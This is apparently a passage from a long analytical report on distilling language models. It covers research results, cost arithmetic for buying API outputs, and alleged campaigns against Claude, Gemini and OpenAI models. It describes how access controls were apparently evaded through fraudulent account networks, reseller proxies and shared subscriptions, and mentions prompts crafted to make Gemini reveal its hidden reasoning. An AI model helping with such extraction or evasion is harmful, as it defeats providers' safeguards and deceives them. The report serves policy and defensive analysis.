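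The s1 student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Its MATH-500 score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% and its GPQA score from 49.0% to 56.6%. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0% on AIME. The student solved two more AIME problems, reaching 56.7%, when software added the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop reasoning and made it continue. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scores rise with longer reasoning in the same way whether or not a model has learned from another model's traces, mainly because cutting the reasoning short lowers scores. The evidence for distillation in s1 is therefore the rise to 50.0%.

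The researchers had to generate tens of thousands of traces to select the 1,000, because they used trace length to choose among the questions. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, gave AIME scores around 30% worse on average, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement. Correctness seems to have mattered less, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

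A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. The student model presumably already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the examples trained it to use that knowledge by reasoning at length and checking its work. Gudibande and colleagues likewise hold that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge from its earlier training.

Smaller students seem to need far more examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 experiments to find out how to build a good set of reasoning examples. Most of the experiments used 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Over four generations of the project, the set grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, then 1 million, then 1.2 million, and the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. The recipe for building the set also improved, so the extra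 examples do not account for the whole rise.

The final student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA. The researchers put these scores 15.3 and 20.5 points above those of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. This implies that DeepSeek's model scored about 33% on GPQA, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Differences in how the two teams ran the test probably explain some of that gap.

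Several findings by Guha and colleagues would save a distiller money. Sampling several answers to each question let them enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold and greatly improved the results, so a distiller can use fewer questions. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or 16. None of the many ways they tried to filter out bad answers helped significantly.

### What changed after 2023

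The later students started from much better models. The Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues used already solved 84% of MATH-500, while the LLaMA models of 2023 were weak at mathematics and programming. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that a better starting model would matter most.

The training data had also changed, from finished answers in the 2023 conversations to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem in the later datasets. DeepSeek's dataset was nearly 30 times as large as the biggest one in the 2023 experiments, but the s1 result shows that a strong student can improve greatly with only 1,000 examples, compared with more than 80,000 in the broad dataset of 2023.

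Tasks with checkable answers made it possible to train a reasoning teacher such as R1, because a program could score its attempts. It is less clear that the student's data needs checkable answers, since students learned well from unfiltered or partly wrong solutions. Mathematics may also be easier to transfer than trivia, because a habit of checking one's algebra helps with most problems, while knowing who sang one song does not help with the next question.

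These studies changed the base model, the data and the tests together, so it is unclear from them how much each contributed. DeepSeek's comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model is better controlled, because both versions were the same size and came from the same model family. But it still compares two complete training methods, so it does not separate the value of the traces from that of the final answers.

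Olmo 3 shows how collected answers fit into a full training process. Its developers published their data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, they first trained the model on general text, then fine-tuned it on reasoning examples, trained it on preferences between better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples also improved mathematics and programming in a version of the model that answers without a long trace. Its answers did not get longer, so the improvement didn't come only from writing more.

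*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is "narrowing the gap" to the best open-weight models of its size, such as Qwen 3, after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other models' output at several stages, but they also made many other choices that affected the result, so the comparison cannot show how much of the reduction in tokens came from distillation.

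### The best teacher is not always the strongest model

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Qwen model, than from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the relevant tests. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one.

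There is no settled explanation for why a small student can learn more from a smaller teacher than from a stronger one. The smaller teacher may write in steps the student can follow, while the stronger one skips steps or relies on knowledge the student lacks. The student's probabilities would then start further from the stronger teacher's, and it might not have the capacity to match them.

How much a provider can protect by restricting access to its best model depends on whether distillers have another good teacher. If a weaker open-weight model is an equally good teacher for mathematics, distillers can download it and generate as many raw traces as their chips allow. The best hosted models matter more for tasks that no open-weight model can demonstrate well enough.

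Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, may be such a case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he thought no other model handled these tasks quite as well, and that its output was more valuable for training than that of earlier Claude models. He expected the advantage to shrink within months. The exchanges would be informative even if the provider hides the model's reasoning between steps, because the customer's own software runs the tools and can record each action and its result.

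But the experiments with R1, s1 and OpenThoughts tested problems that a model answers in a single response, and an agent has more opportunities to deviate from what its teacher demonstrated. If a student has a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it will complete a 100-step task only 13% of the time. A high score on AIME is little evidence that a student can do this. DeepSeek did not apply much reinforcement learning to software engineering when it trained R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model was not much better at such work than its predecessor. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repairs, while its predecessor solved 42.0%.

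### How much computing distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation could let a developer get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. It tentatively concluded that distillation narrows the gap between developers and rivals with ten times their computing power, but doesn't close it. Epoch AI calls the evidence "patchy", and each part of it has problems.

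The estimate relies partly on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Without distillation, a model would apparently need several times as much computing in its initial training to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. Because of this difference, Epoch AI warns against relying on individual tests. A developer can train a student to do well on the kind of problem a test contains without making it equally good at anything else.

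For a broader measure, Epoch AI used Olmo 3 and its sixfold saving in training tokens. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, while its developers said only that they were narrowing the gap. Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper limit on distillation's contribution because the developers also made other improvements. The token count also excludes the computing used to generate the synthetic data, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts at about 4.9 million processor-hours.

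Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from larger ones, and infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall. One reason for caution is that the crowd workers of 2023 could also barely tell the students from the teacher. Another is that OpenAI could draw on its teachers' internal data.

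Epoch AI combined savings in tokens with savings in parameters, and says it is unclear how either translates into computing. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student looks almost as large as R1 in Epoch AI's table, because the table counts only the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the student is about 21 times smaller to store but needs nearly as much computing per token.

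The saving also depends on someone having already paid to train a good base model. DeepSeek built its student models on base models from Alibaba and Meta. A developer who has to train its own base model will save less, and Epoch AI expects any developer who wants strong reasoning to need its own practice environments and reinforcement learning as well. If the goal is one narrow ability and a suitable base model is free to download, the saving can be far larger than several-fold.

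## What one exchange costs the learner

Providers charge one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. A distiller also discards some of the answers it buys, usually because they are wrong or badly formatted, which raises the price of the ones it keeps. Suppose a request has $n_{\text{in}}$ tokens and its answer has $n_{\text{out}}$, at prices of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token. If the distiller keeps a share $k$ of the answers, each example it can train on costs

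$$c = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{k}$$

If an API charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 3,000-token request costs 1.5 cents and a 12,000-token answer costs 30 cents, for a total of 31.5 cents. If the distiller throws away half of its answers, each one it keeps costs 63 cents.

The kept share can be far smaller than half. Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,029. At the price above, the whole pool would have cost about $18,600, or $18.60 per example kept. (They used a Gemini model, so their actual bill was different.)

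Hidden reasoning also raises the effective price, because the customer pays for tokens it can't read. If 8,000 of the 12,000 output tokens are hidden, the distiller gets only 4,000 readable tokens for its $0.32, or about $79 per million.

### The alleged Claude campaigns at list price

MiniMax was the heaviest user among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026, with over 13 million exchanges by Anthropic's count. At $0.32 each, those exchanges would have cost about $4.1 million. If MiniMax discarded half the answers, it would have paid that much for 6.5 million examples.

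This calculation uses the prices that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* reports the price cut, and Anthropic kept the new prices through Opus 4.8. But some of the collecting probably took place before the price cut. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) dates MiniMax's activity to late 2025 and names both Sonnet and Opus models. The table shows the cost of the same exchange at the rates Anthropic listed in October 2025, at the Opus 4.5 rates, and at the late-2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

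| Claude model | Prices from | Input / output, per million tokens | One exchange | 13 million exchanges |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | $3 / $15 | $0.19 | $2.5 million |
| Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | $15 / $75 | $0.95 | $12.3 million |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 / $25 | $0.32 | $4.1 million |
| Opus 5.5 | late 2026 | $4 / $20 | $0.25 | $3.3 million |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | $8 / $40 | $0.50 | $6.6 million |

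The fall in price from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. An exchange of the same length in words would cost $0.33 on Opus 5.5.

In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a range that includes the 15,000 in the example above. This gave him an estimated total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The two companies' bill would be $3.75 million to $10 million if all of those tokens were output at $25 per million, or about $3.2 million to $8.4 million if a fifth were input, as in the example.

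Lambert had to guess the number of tokens because Anthropic had published a count of exchanges instead. He notes that Anthropic did not confirm whether the exchanges went through the API, the chat app or its programming tool, Claude Code. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

At the same $0.32 per exchange, DeepSeek's share of the alleged exchanges, about 150,000, would have cost $47,000. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). Those would have cost $9.1 million. Bills of this size are not unusual for Anthropic, since more than 1,000 of its customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year in April 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

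A distiller who wants something narrower can spend far less. A set of 4 billion tokens, about the size DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students, would cost $100,000 at $25 per million tokens. DeepSeek had already removed the wrong answers from its set, so a buyer who had to discard half would pay $200,000 to end up with a set of that size.

### Long agent sessions

These sums assume that each request stands alone. Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot were mostly after agent abilities, such as programming with tools, and an agent's costs add up differently. After every step the customer's software sends the whole history again, including each file the agent has opened and each error message it has received. If a session starts with $a$ tokens and every step adds $d$ more, then over $T$ steps the customer sends

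$$T a + d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it soon dominates.

Suppose a session starts with 10,000 tokens and runs for 50 steps. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500. Over the session, the customer sends a total of 2.95 million input tokens and receives 25,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the session costs $15.38, of which 63 cents is for output.

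Providers discount this kind of repetition through *prompt caching*. The provider stores its processing of the text it has received and charges much less when the next request begins with the same text. For a model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.50 per million to reuse it. In the example, the customer stores 108,000 tokens and reuses 2.84 million, which lowers the price of the session from $15.38 to $2.72. On Opus 5.5, which has a larger discount for reuse, the session would cost $1.61.

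Each of the 50 steps is a separate exchange, so an exchange costs about 31 cents without caching and 5 cents with it. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were steps like these, they would have cost about $4 million without caching and $0.7 million with it. They would also have contained only 6.5 billion tokens written by Claude, far fewer than Lambert's estimate implies. We can't reliably estimate the cost or the amount of training material from the number of exchanges without knowing what kind of work the model was doing.

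### What a distiller actually pays

Few large buyers pay the full list price. Anthropic takes 50% off for *batch* requests, which it answers later. A distiller collecting solutions to mathematics problems can wait, and would pay about $2 million instead of $4.1 million for 13 million of the single-request exchanges. Batch rates save little on agent tasks, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Anthropic also negotiates unlisted volume discounts case by case.

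Subscriptions can also lower the cost. The three agencies say that Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers who divide one $200 Claude Max plan among several customers, because a heavy user can get far more usage from the flat fee than from spending the same amount on the API. Qian does not quantify the difference.

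The saving depends on heavy use of each account. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts work out to about 670 exchanges per account. At $0.32 each, those would have cost about $210 through the API, only slightly more than one month of the $200 plan. Setting up an account adds less than half a cent per exchange, based on the total payment of about $3 per completed registration that Cheng reports in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*.

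Resellers advertise even lower prices. Qian found that Chinese resellers, known as "transfer stations", usually charged 1 yuan for tokens with a list price of $1, and puts their discounts at 70% to 90%. At those discounts, 13 million exchanges would cost between $0.4 million and $1.2 million.

But the buyer may not get the model it paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. A model that resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the model Google sells directly. A distiller who trains on such answers is unknowingly using a weaker teacher. In the formula, substitution lowers $k$ by an amount that is hard to measure.

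Resellers who switch often between accounts also lose the caching discount, because one account cannot reuse what another has stored. Without caching, the 50-step session has a list price of $15.38, so it would cost $1.54 to $4.61 from a reseller. A direct customer with caching would pay $2.72, which means that buying from a reseller may not save money on long agent sessions.

All of these are prices that a distiller could have paid. What the accused companies really paid does not seem to be public.

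### Costs that do not grow with each exchange

The price of an exchange is a *marginal cost*, the cost of buying one more. A developer also has *fixed costs*, which stay the same whether it collects ten thousand answers or ten million. It has to write or find the requests, build software to check the answers, and work out how to combine them with the rest of the training data. Lambert calls this last task "fundamentally a research problem".

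If the fixed costs come to $F$ and the developer keeps $N$ examples, the full cost per example is $c + F/N$. If $F$ were $10 million, a figure invented for illustration, 6.5 million examples at $0.63 would have a full cost of $2.17 each. With 100,000 examples, the full cost would be more than $100 each, and the provider's price would be less than 1% of it.

Staff alone can cost as much as the answers. In a note to its April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI puts a junior DeepSeek researcher's pay at roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a team of 25 would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Experiments also need chips. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that developers who copy others' ideas still have to test what works.

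Purchased answers do not remove the cost of reinforcement learning either, which the developer still has to run on its own chips.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A long argument about DeepSeek comes from the difference between the cost of one training run and the full cost of a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Many commentators repeated this figure as the price of building a model to rival the best American ones.

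DeepSeek had claimed less than that. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek said in its report that the sum covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the rent is assumed, the sum does not show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips. It also excludes salaries and the later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

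The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for another reason, that it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure does leave out the cost of data, but DeepSeek had said that it excluded research on data. The people who presented the figure as the whole cost of the model dropped that qualification.

The cost of purchased answers would probably have added little to DeepSeek's figure. The agencies say the six accused companies together extracted "billions of tokens". A billion output tokens cost $25,000 at $25 per million, or $75,000 at the 2025 price of Opus 4.1. Doubling DeepSeek's figure would take about 223 billion tokens at the lower price.

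Release dates are also a problem for the agencies' argument. The agencies list Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. All four came out after the original V3 and R1, so their answers can only have gone into later versions, which the $5.6 million does not cover. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to have been used for the originals.

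But the agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself, which could be many times the price of the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. His claim is ambiguous in the same way. The answers are certainly cheap, but a developer's total costs include much that it cannot buy from a rival's API.

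### Paying experts or renting chips instead

Human experts are the most expensive alternative. If an expert earns $50 an hour, $0.32 buys 23 seconds of work. A person would need at least a day to write a 12,000-token answer, which is about 9,000 words. Even if each example took only an hour, 6,500 experts would need a year to write 13 million of them. Developers therefore tend to save experts for work that models cannot yet do or check.

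Chinese developers may also find it harder to hire people to produce training data. Interconnected, a technology newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, argues that companies distill mainly because they lack good data. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and found no equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to produce training data for American developers. One team had tried Chinese suppliers but stopped because the quality was poor. The author expects large technology groups to need distillation less, since they have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, if true, is evidence against that prediction.

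A developer could also rent chips and generate answers with an open-weight model. RAND estimates that running stolen weights would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. If running an open-weight model costs about the same, the 156 billion output tokens in 13 million answers would cost at most about $780,000, compared with $3.9 million at Anthropic's list price. Someone who has the chips and an adequate teacher can therefore make answers for much less than Anthropic charges, though paying Anthropic's price gets them a better teacher.

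The buyer also doesn't have to find chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, $4.1 million would pay for about 230 chips for a year. But Lambert points out that a large research cluster requires a very large financial commitment, while an API customer pays as it goes and can stop at any time. The API customer can also start sooner. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that some Chinese developers, short of chips and good data, distilled from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast".

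### Why the provider can lose on a paid exchange

A developer can store the answers it collects and train on them repeatedly. It can use the same set to compare training recipes, train models of several sizes, and start work on the next generation. If ten training runs use a $4.1 million collection, the answers cost $410,000 per run. Other developers can also obtain the collection. Qian mentions several sets of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning outputs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, with no clear indication of where they came from.

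Unlike an answer, a grade applies only to one particular attempt by the student, so the developer has to pay for a new grade each time the student tries the question again. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, having a hosted model read a 6,000-token attempt and write a 500-token assessment costs about 4 cents, or 68 cents for 16 attempts at one question. Collected answers also lose value as better teachers appear.

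Anthropic charges the same for an answer whether the customer reads it once or trains ten models on it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. By that outside estimate, Anthropic would keep about $1.8 million of a $4.1 million bill after paying to serve the requests.

Anthropic loses revenue later, if the student model competes with Claude. Suppose the student's developer offers it at a low price and wins over five customers who had each been spending $1 million a year on Claude. Within a year, Anthropic would lose more revenue than it had received for all 13 million exchanges. Distilling Claude would have caused that loss only if the customers would otherwise have stayed, and some might have left anyway for a cheap rival distilled from another model.

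The provider loses money on some exchanges immediately. A customer who uses a flat-rate plan heavily enough can cost the provider more in computing than the plan brings in. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises an investigation into resellers who obtained tokens with free trials, stolen credit cards and reversed payments. The provider then earns nothing for the computing, even though the customer has paid the reseller. According to its price pages, Anthropic offered new API users a small amount of free credit in 2025, but now offers none and requires a first purchase of at least $5.

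## The customer channels that reach learners abroad

Citing national security, Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers therefore has to use an account that seems to belong to someone else, buy access from an intermediary, or find answers that other people have already collected. Most of the public information about these channels comes from American AI companies and the US government, which accuse Chinese developers of using them.

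### Accounts with the provider or a cloud company

The most direct channel is an ordinary account with the provider. The account holder may work for the developer that wants the answers or be a stranger paid to register. The provider sees a name, an email address, a payment method, the network address the requests come from, and the text of every request.

Prompts used to copy a model's abilities often look harmless. Anthropic's example, which resembles requests it received repeatedly, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many paying customers probably write something similar. Anthropic says the request becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

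Anthropic says people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its channels for education, security research and startups. It does not say why, but one reason may be that unusual use is normal there. A startup may send very few requests one week and many the next, and security researchers have good reasons to ask strange questions.

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies that rent out computing power. The cloud company opens the account and sends the bill, so it usually knows more about the customer than the model's developer. A business that already rents servers there attracts little attention when it adds an AI model to its order. Anthropic says networks of fraudulent accounts spread requests across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, so closing one account does not stop them from collecting the model's outputs. Each company sees only its own part of the traffic,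 so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare what they see.

### Aggregators and transfer stations

An *aggregator* offers models from many developers through a single interface. Software companies use aggregators to compare models, or to switch to another model when one is unavailable. The aggregator has the account with each provider, so the provider may learn little about who wrote the requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Combining many customers' requests in one stream can obscure who sent them even if the aggregator doesn't intend to help anyone distill a model.

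Transfer stations, the Chinese grey-market resellers that advertise steep discounts, sell access to people the provider refuses to serve. Their customers can include students and programmers as well as AI developers. To the provider, the requests appear to come from a customer in a permitted country. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says the network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder.

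Even a reseller with nothing to hide would have a mixture of customers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American policy institute, points out that a reseller's presence does not prove that all its customers are distilling. Suppose a reseller forwards 10 million requests a month, and 1 million of them come from a company that trains models. Counting all the reseller's traffic as distillation would overstate it at least tenfold, since even the 1 million would include requests from the company's engineers for help with their own work.

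### Shared subscriptions and other people's conversations

The three agencies say that teams of Chinese developers share single premium subscriptions. To the provider, a team sharing a subscription looks like one very heavy user, much like a programmer who leaves an agent running all day. The agencies also describe pools of premium accounts that spread requests to stay within each account's usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

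A developer could also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model. A reseller handles every request and answer it forwards, so it could keep copies and sell them. The provider would see only a conversation with a customer who really wanted help, and would have no contact with the buyer.

Such logs could make good training data because they would contain requests from people doing real work, which are hard to obtain. A single request from an agent could also contain a record of hours of work, since it includes the history of the session.

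There is little public evidence that Chinese developers buy logs on a large scale, and Anthropic does not mention the practice in its February disclosure. If developers do buy logs, a provider's count of suspicious requests will not include the answers they get this way.

### OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. DeepSeek had just released R1, which alarmed investors in American technology companies.

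In a memo on 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* also quotes OpenAI's claim that the employees had written code to obtain outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways". OpenAI based at least part of these claims on an internal review, Taipei Times (2026) reported.

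Writing code that sends requests to a model is the normal way to use an API. The more serious parts of the accusation are the hidden route and the purpose, and OpenAI would have had to infer the purpose from the requests or learn it another way. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

American politicians have described the case with more certainty than OpenAI did in 2025. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said in response to the memo that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In written testimony to the same committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood called DeepSeek's creation of R1 the first highly publicised distillation attack. He cited a paper in which he said DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many places, so using it does not by itself prove that DeepSeek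 broke OpenAI's rules.

### Google's case of 100,000 prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's memo but names no company. Google said it had found and disrupted attempts by researchers and private companies around the world to copy Gemini. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on its most advanced models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

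In the one case it describes in detail, Google identified more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it does not say how many useful answers the sender had received by then.

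Academic projects have worked on a similar scale. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected more than half as many reasoning traces from a Gemini model as there were prompts in Google's case, so a provider cannot tell a commercial rival from a university group by the number of prompts alone. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero.

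### Anthropic's accusations against three developers

Anthropic gave much larger numbers on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The table gives Anthropic's own figures.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Date of accusation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given separately | February 2026 |
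| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given separately | February 2026 |
| These three together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies in the February disclosure, but it accounts for less than 1% of their exchanges. According to Anthropic, it was interested in reasoning and in having Claude grade answers against criteria, since the grades could be used as scores for reinforcement learning. It also asked for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

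Anthropic noticed that several accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It says it traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers using information attached to the requests.

Moonshot's requests concerned agents, programming, data analysis and images. Anthropic says Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made the activity harder to recognise as one operation. It also says that information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later, Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

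MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and tool use. Anthropic linked the requests to the company through similar technical information and compared their timing with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic says it discovered the collection while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

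The quick switch to a new model is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because ordinary programmers also switch on the day a model comes out. The match with individual employees is stronger evidence of who sent the requests, but it does not show what they did with the answers. The requests for grades and step-by-step reasoning are better evidence of the purpose, because they closely resemble the material developers use to train models.

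Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution to each company and that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity. It described the kinds of evidence it had, such as network addresses and information attached to requests, but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

OpenAI's memo offers some support for the pattern that Anthropic described, since OpenAI was reporting on its own accounts and also found DeepSeek staff using intermediaries. An article on Just Security, a site about national security law, says the memo corroborates that pattern. But OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, and its evidence about DeepSeek does not confirm Anthropic's figures for MiniMax or Moonshot.

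### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest claim in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, citing a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw, reports that Anthropic also informed White House officials.

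The alleged collecting began two months after Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation. Music Business Worldwide reports that it targeted agent reasoning, software engineering and long-running tasks. In 45 days, it produced nearly twice as many exchanges as the February disclosure attributed to the other three companies combined.

The total works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account. If a programming agent takes 50 exchanges to finish a task, the average account was doing about half a task a day. Usage was probably uneven, with some accounts closing early and others sending far more. But a provider that looked at one average account would have had little reason to suspect anything.

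Anthropic blamed Alibaba directly in one part of the letter, writing that "Alibaba executed the largest known distillation attack" against it. The phrase "operators affiliated with Alibaba" is less definite because it could mean employees, contractors or somebody working with the laboratory. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give CNBC details, saying only that government and industry needed to coordinate their response.

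The letter was also meant to influence policy. Anthropic sent it the day before a committee hearing and asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories responsible for distillation and to close loopholes in the controls on chips. Anthropic had an interest in the senators taking the problem seriously, though this does not make its figures wrong.

### How to read the exchange counts

SCSP combines Anthropic's accusations into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The exchange total adds "over 16 million" from February to "over 28.8 million" from June. Adding the four companies' separate figures gives 45.35 million, because the three February figures add up to more than the rounded 16 million. Some accounts may appear in both the February and June figures, so the number of different accounts could be lower than 49,000.

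SCSP calls the company figures lower bounds and says nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic reports its figures as "over" a certain number, which also suggests the true totals are higher, and it may have missed some collection entirely. But its figures would be too high if it wrongly attributed other people's requests to the accused companies.

The reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts makes this a real possibility. Anthropic does not say which developer used the network, or whether the network's accounts are among the 24,000 in the February disclosure. If they are, most of the 24,000 accounts belonged to a reseller that also served other people. Anthropic says the three developers generated the 16 million exchanges, so it presumably tried to exclude the other customers' exchanges, but it has not explained how.

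Moonshot seems to have used a different arrangement. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 accounts, Moonshot sent more than 3,400 exchanges through each one on average, about five times the average for the three companies together. It may have had more accounts of its own, or bought kinds of access that allowed heavier use.

Even when an exchange is correctly attributed to an AI developer, the developer may not have trained on it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, including writing and improving code. An engineer at an AI developer can ask Claude to fix a program for the same reasons an engineer at a bank would. The developer could save the exchange and train on it, but an outsider can't tell from the request whether it did.

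### The joint advisory of September 2026

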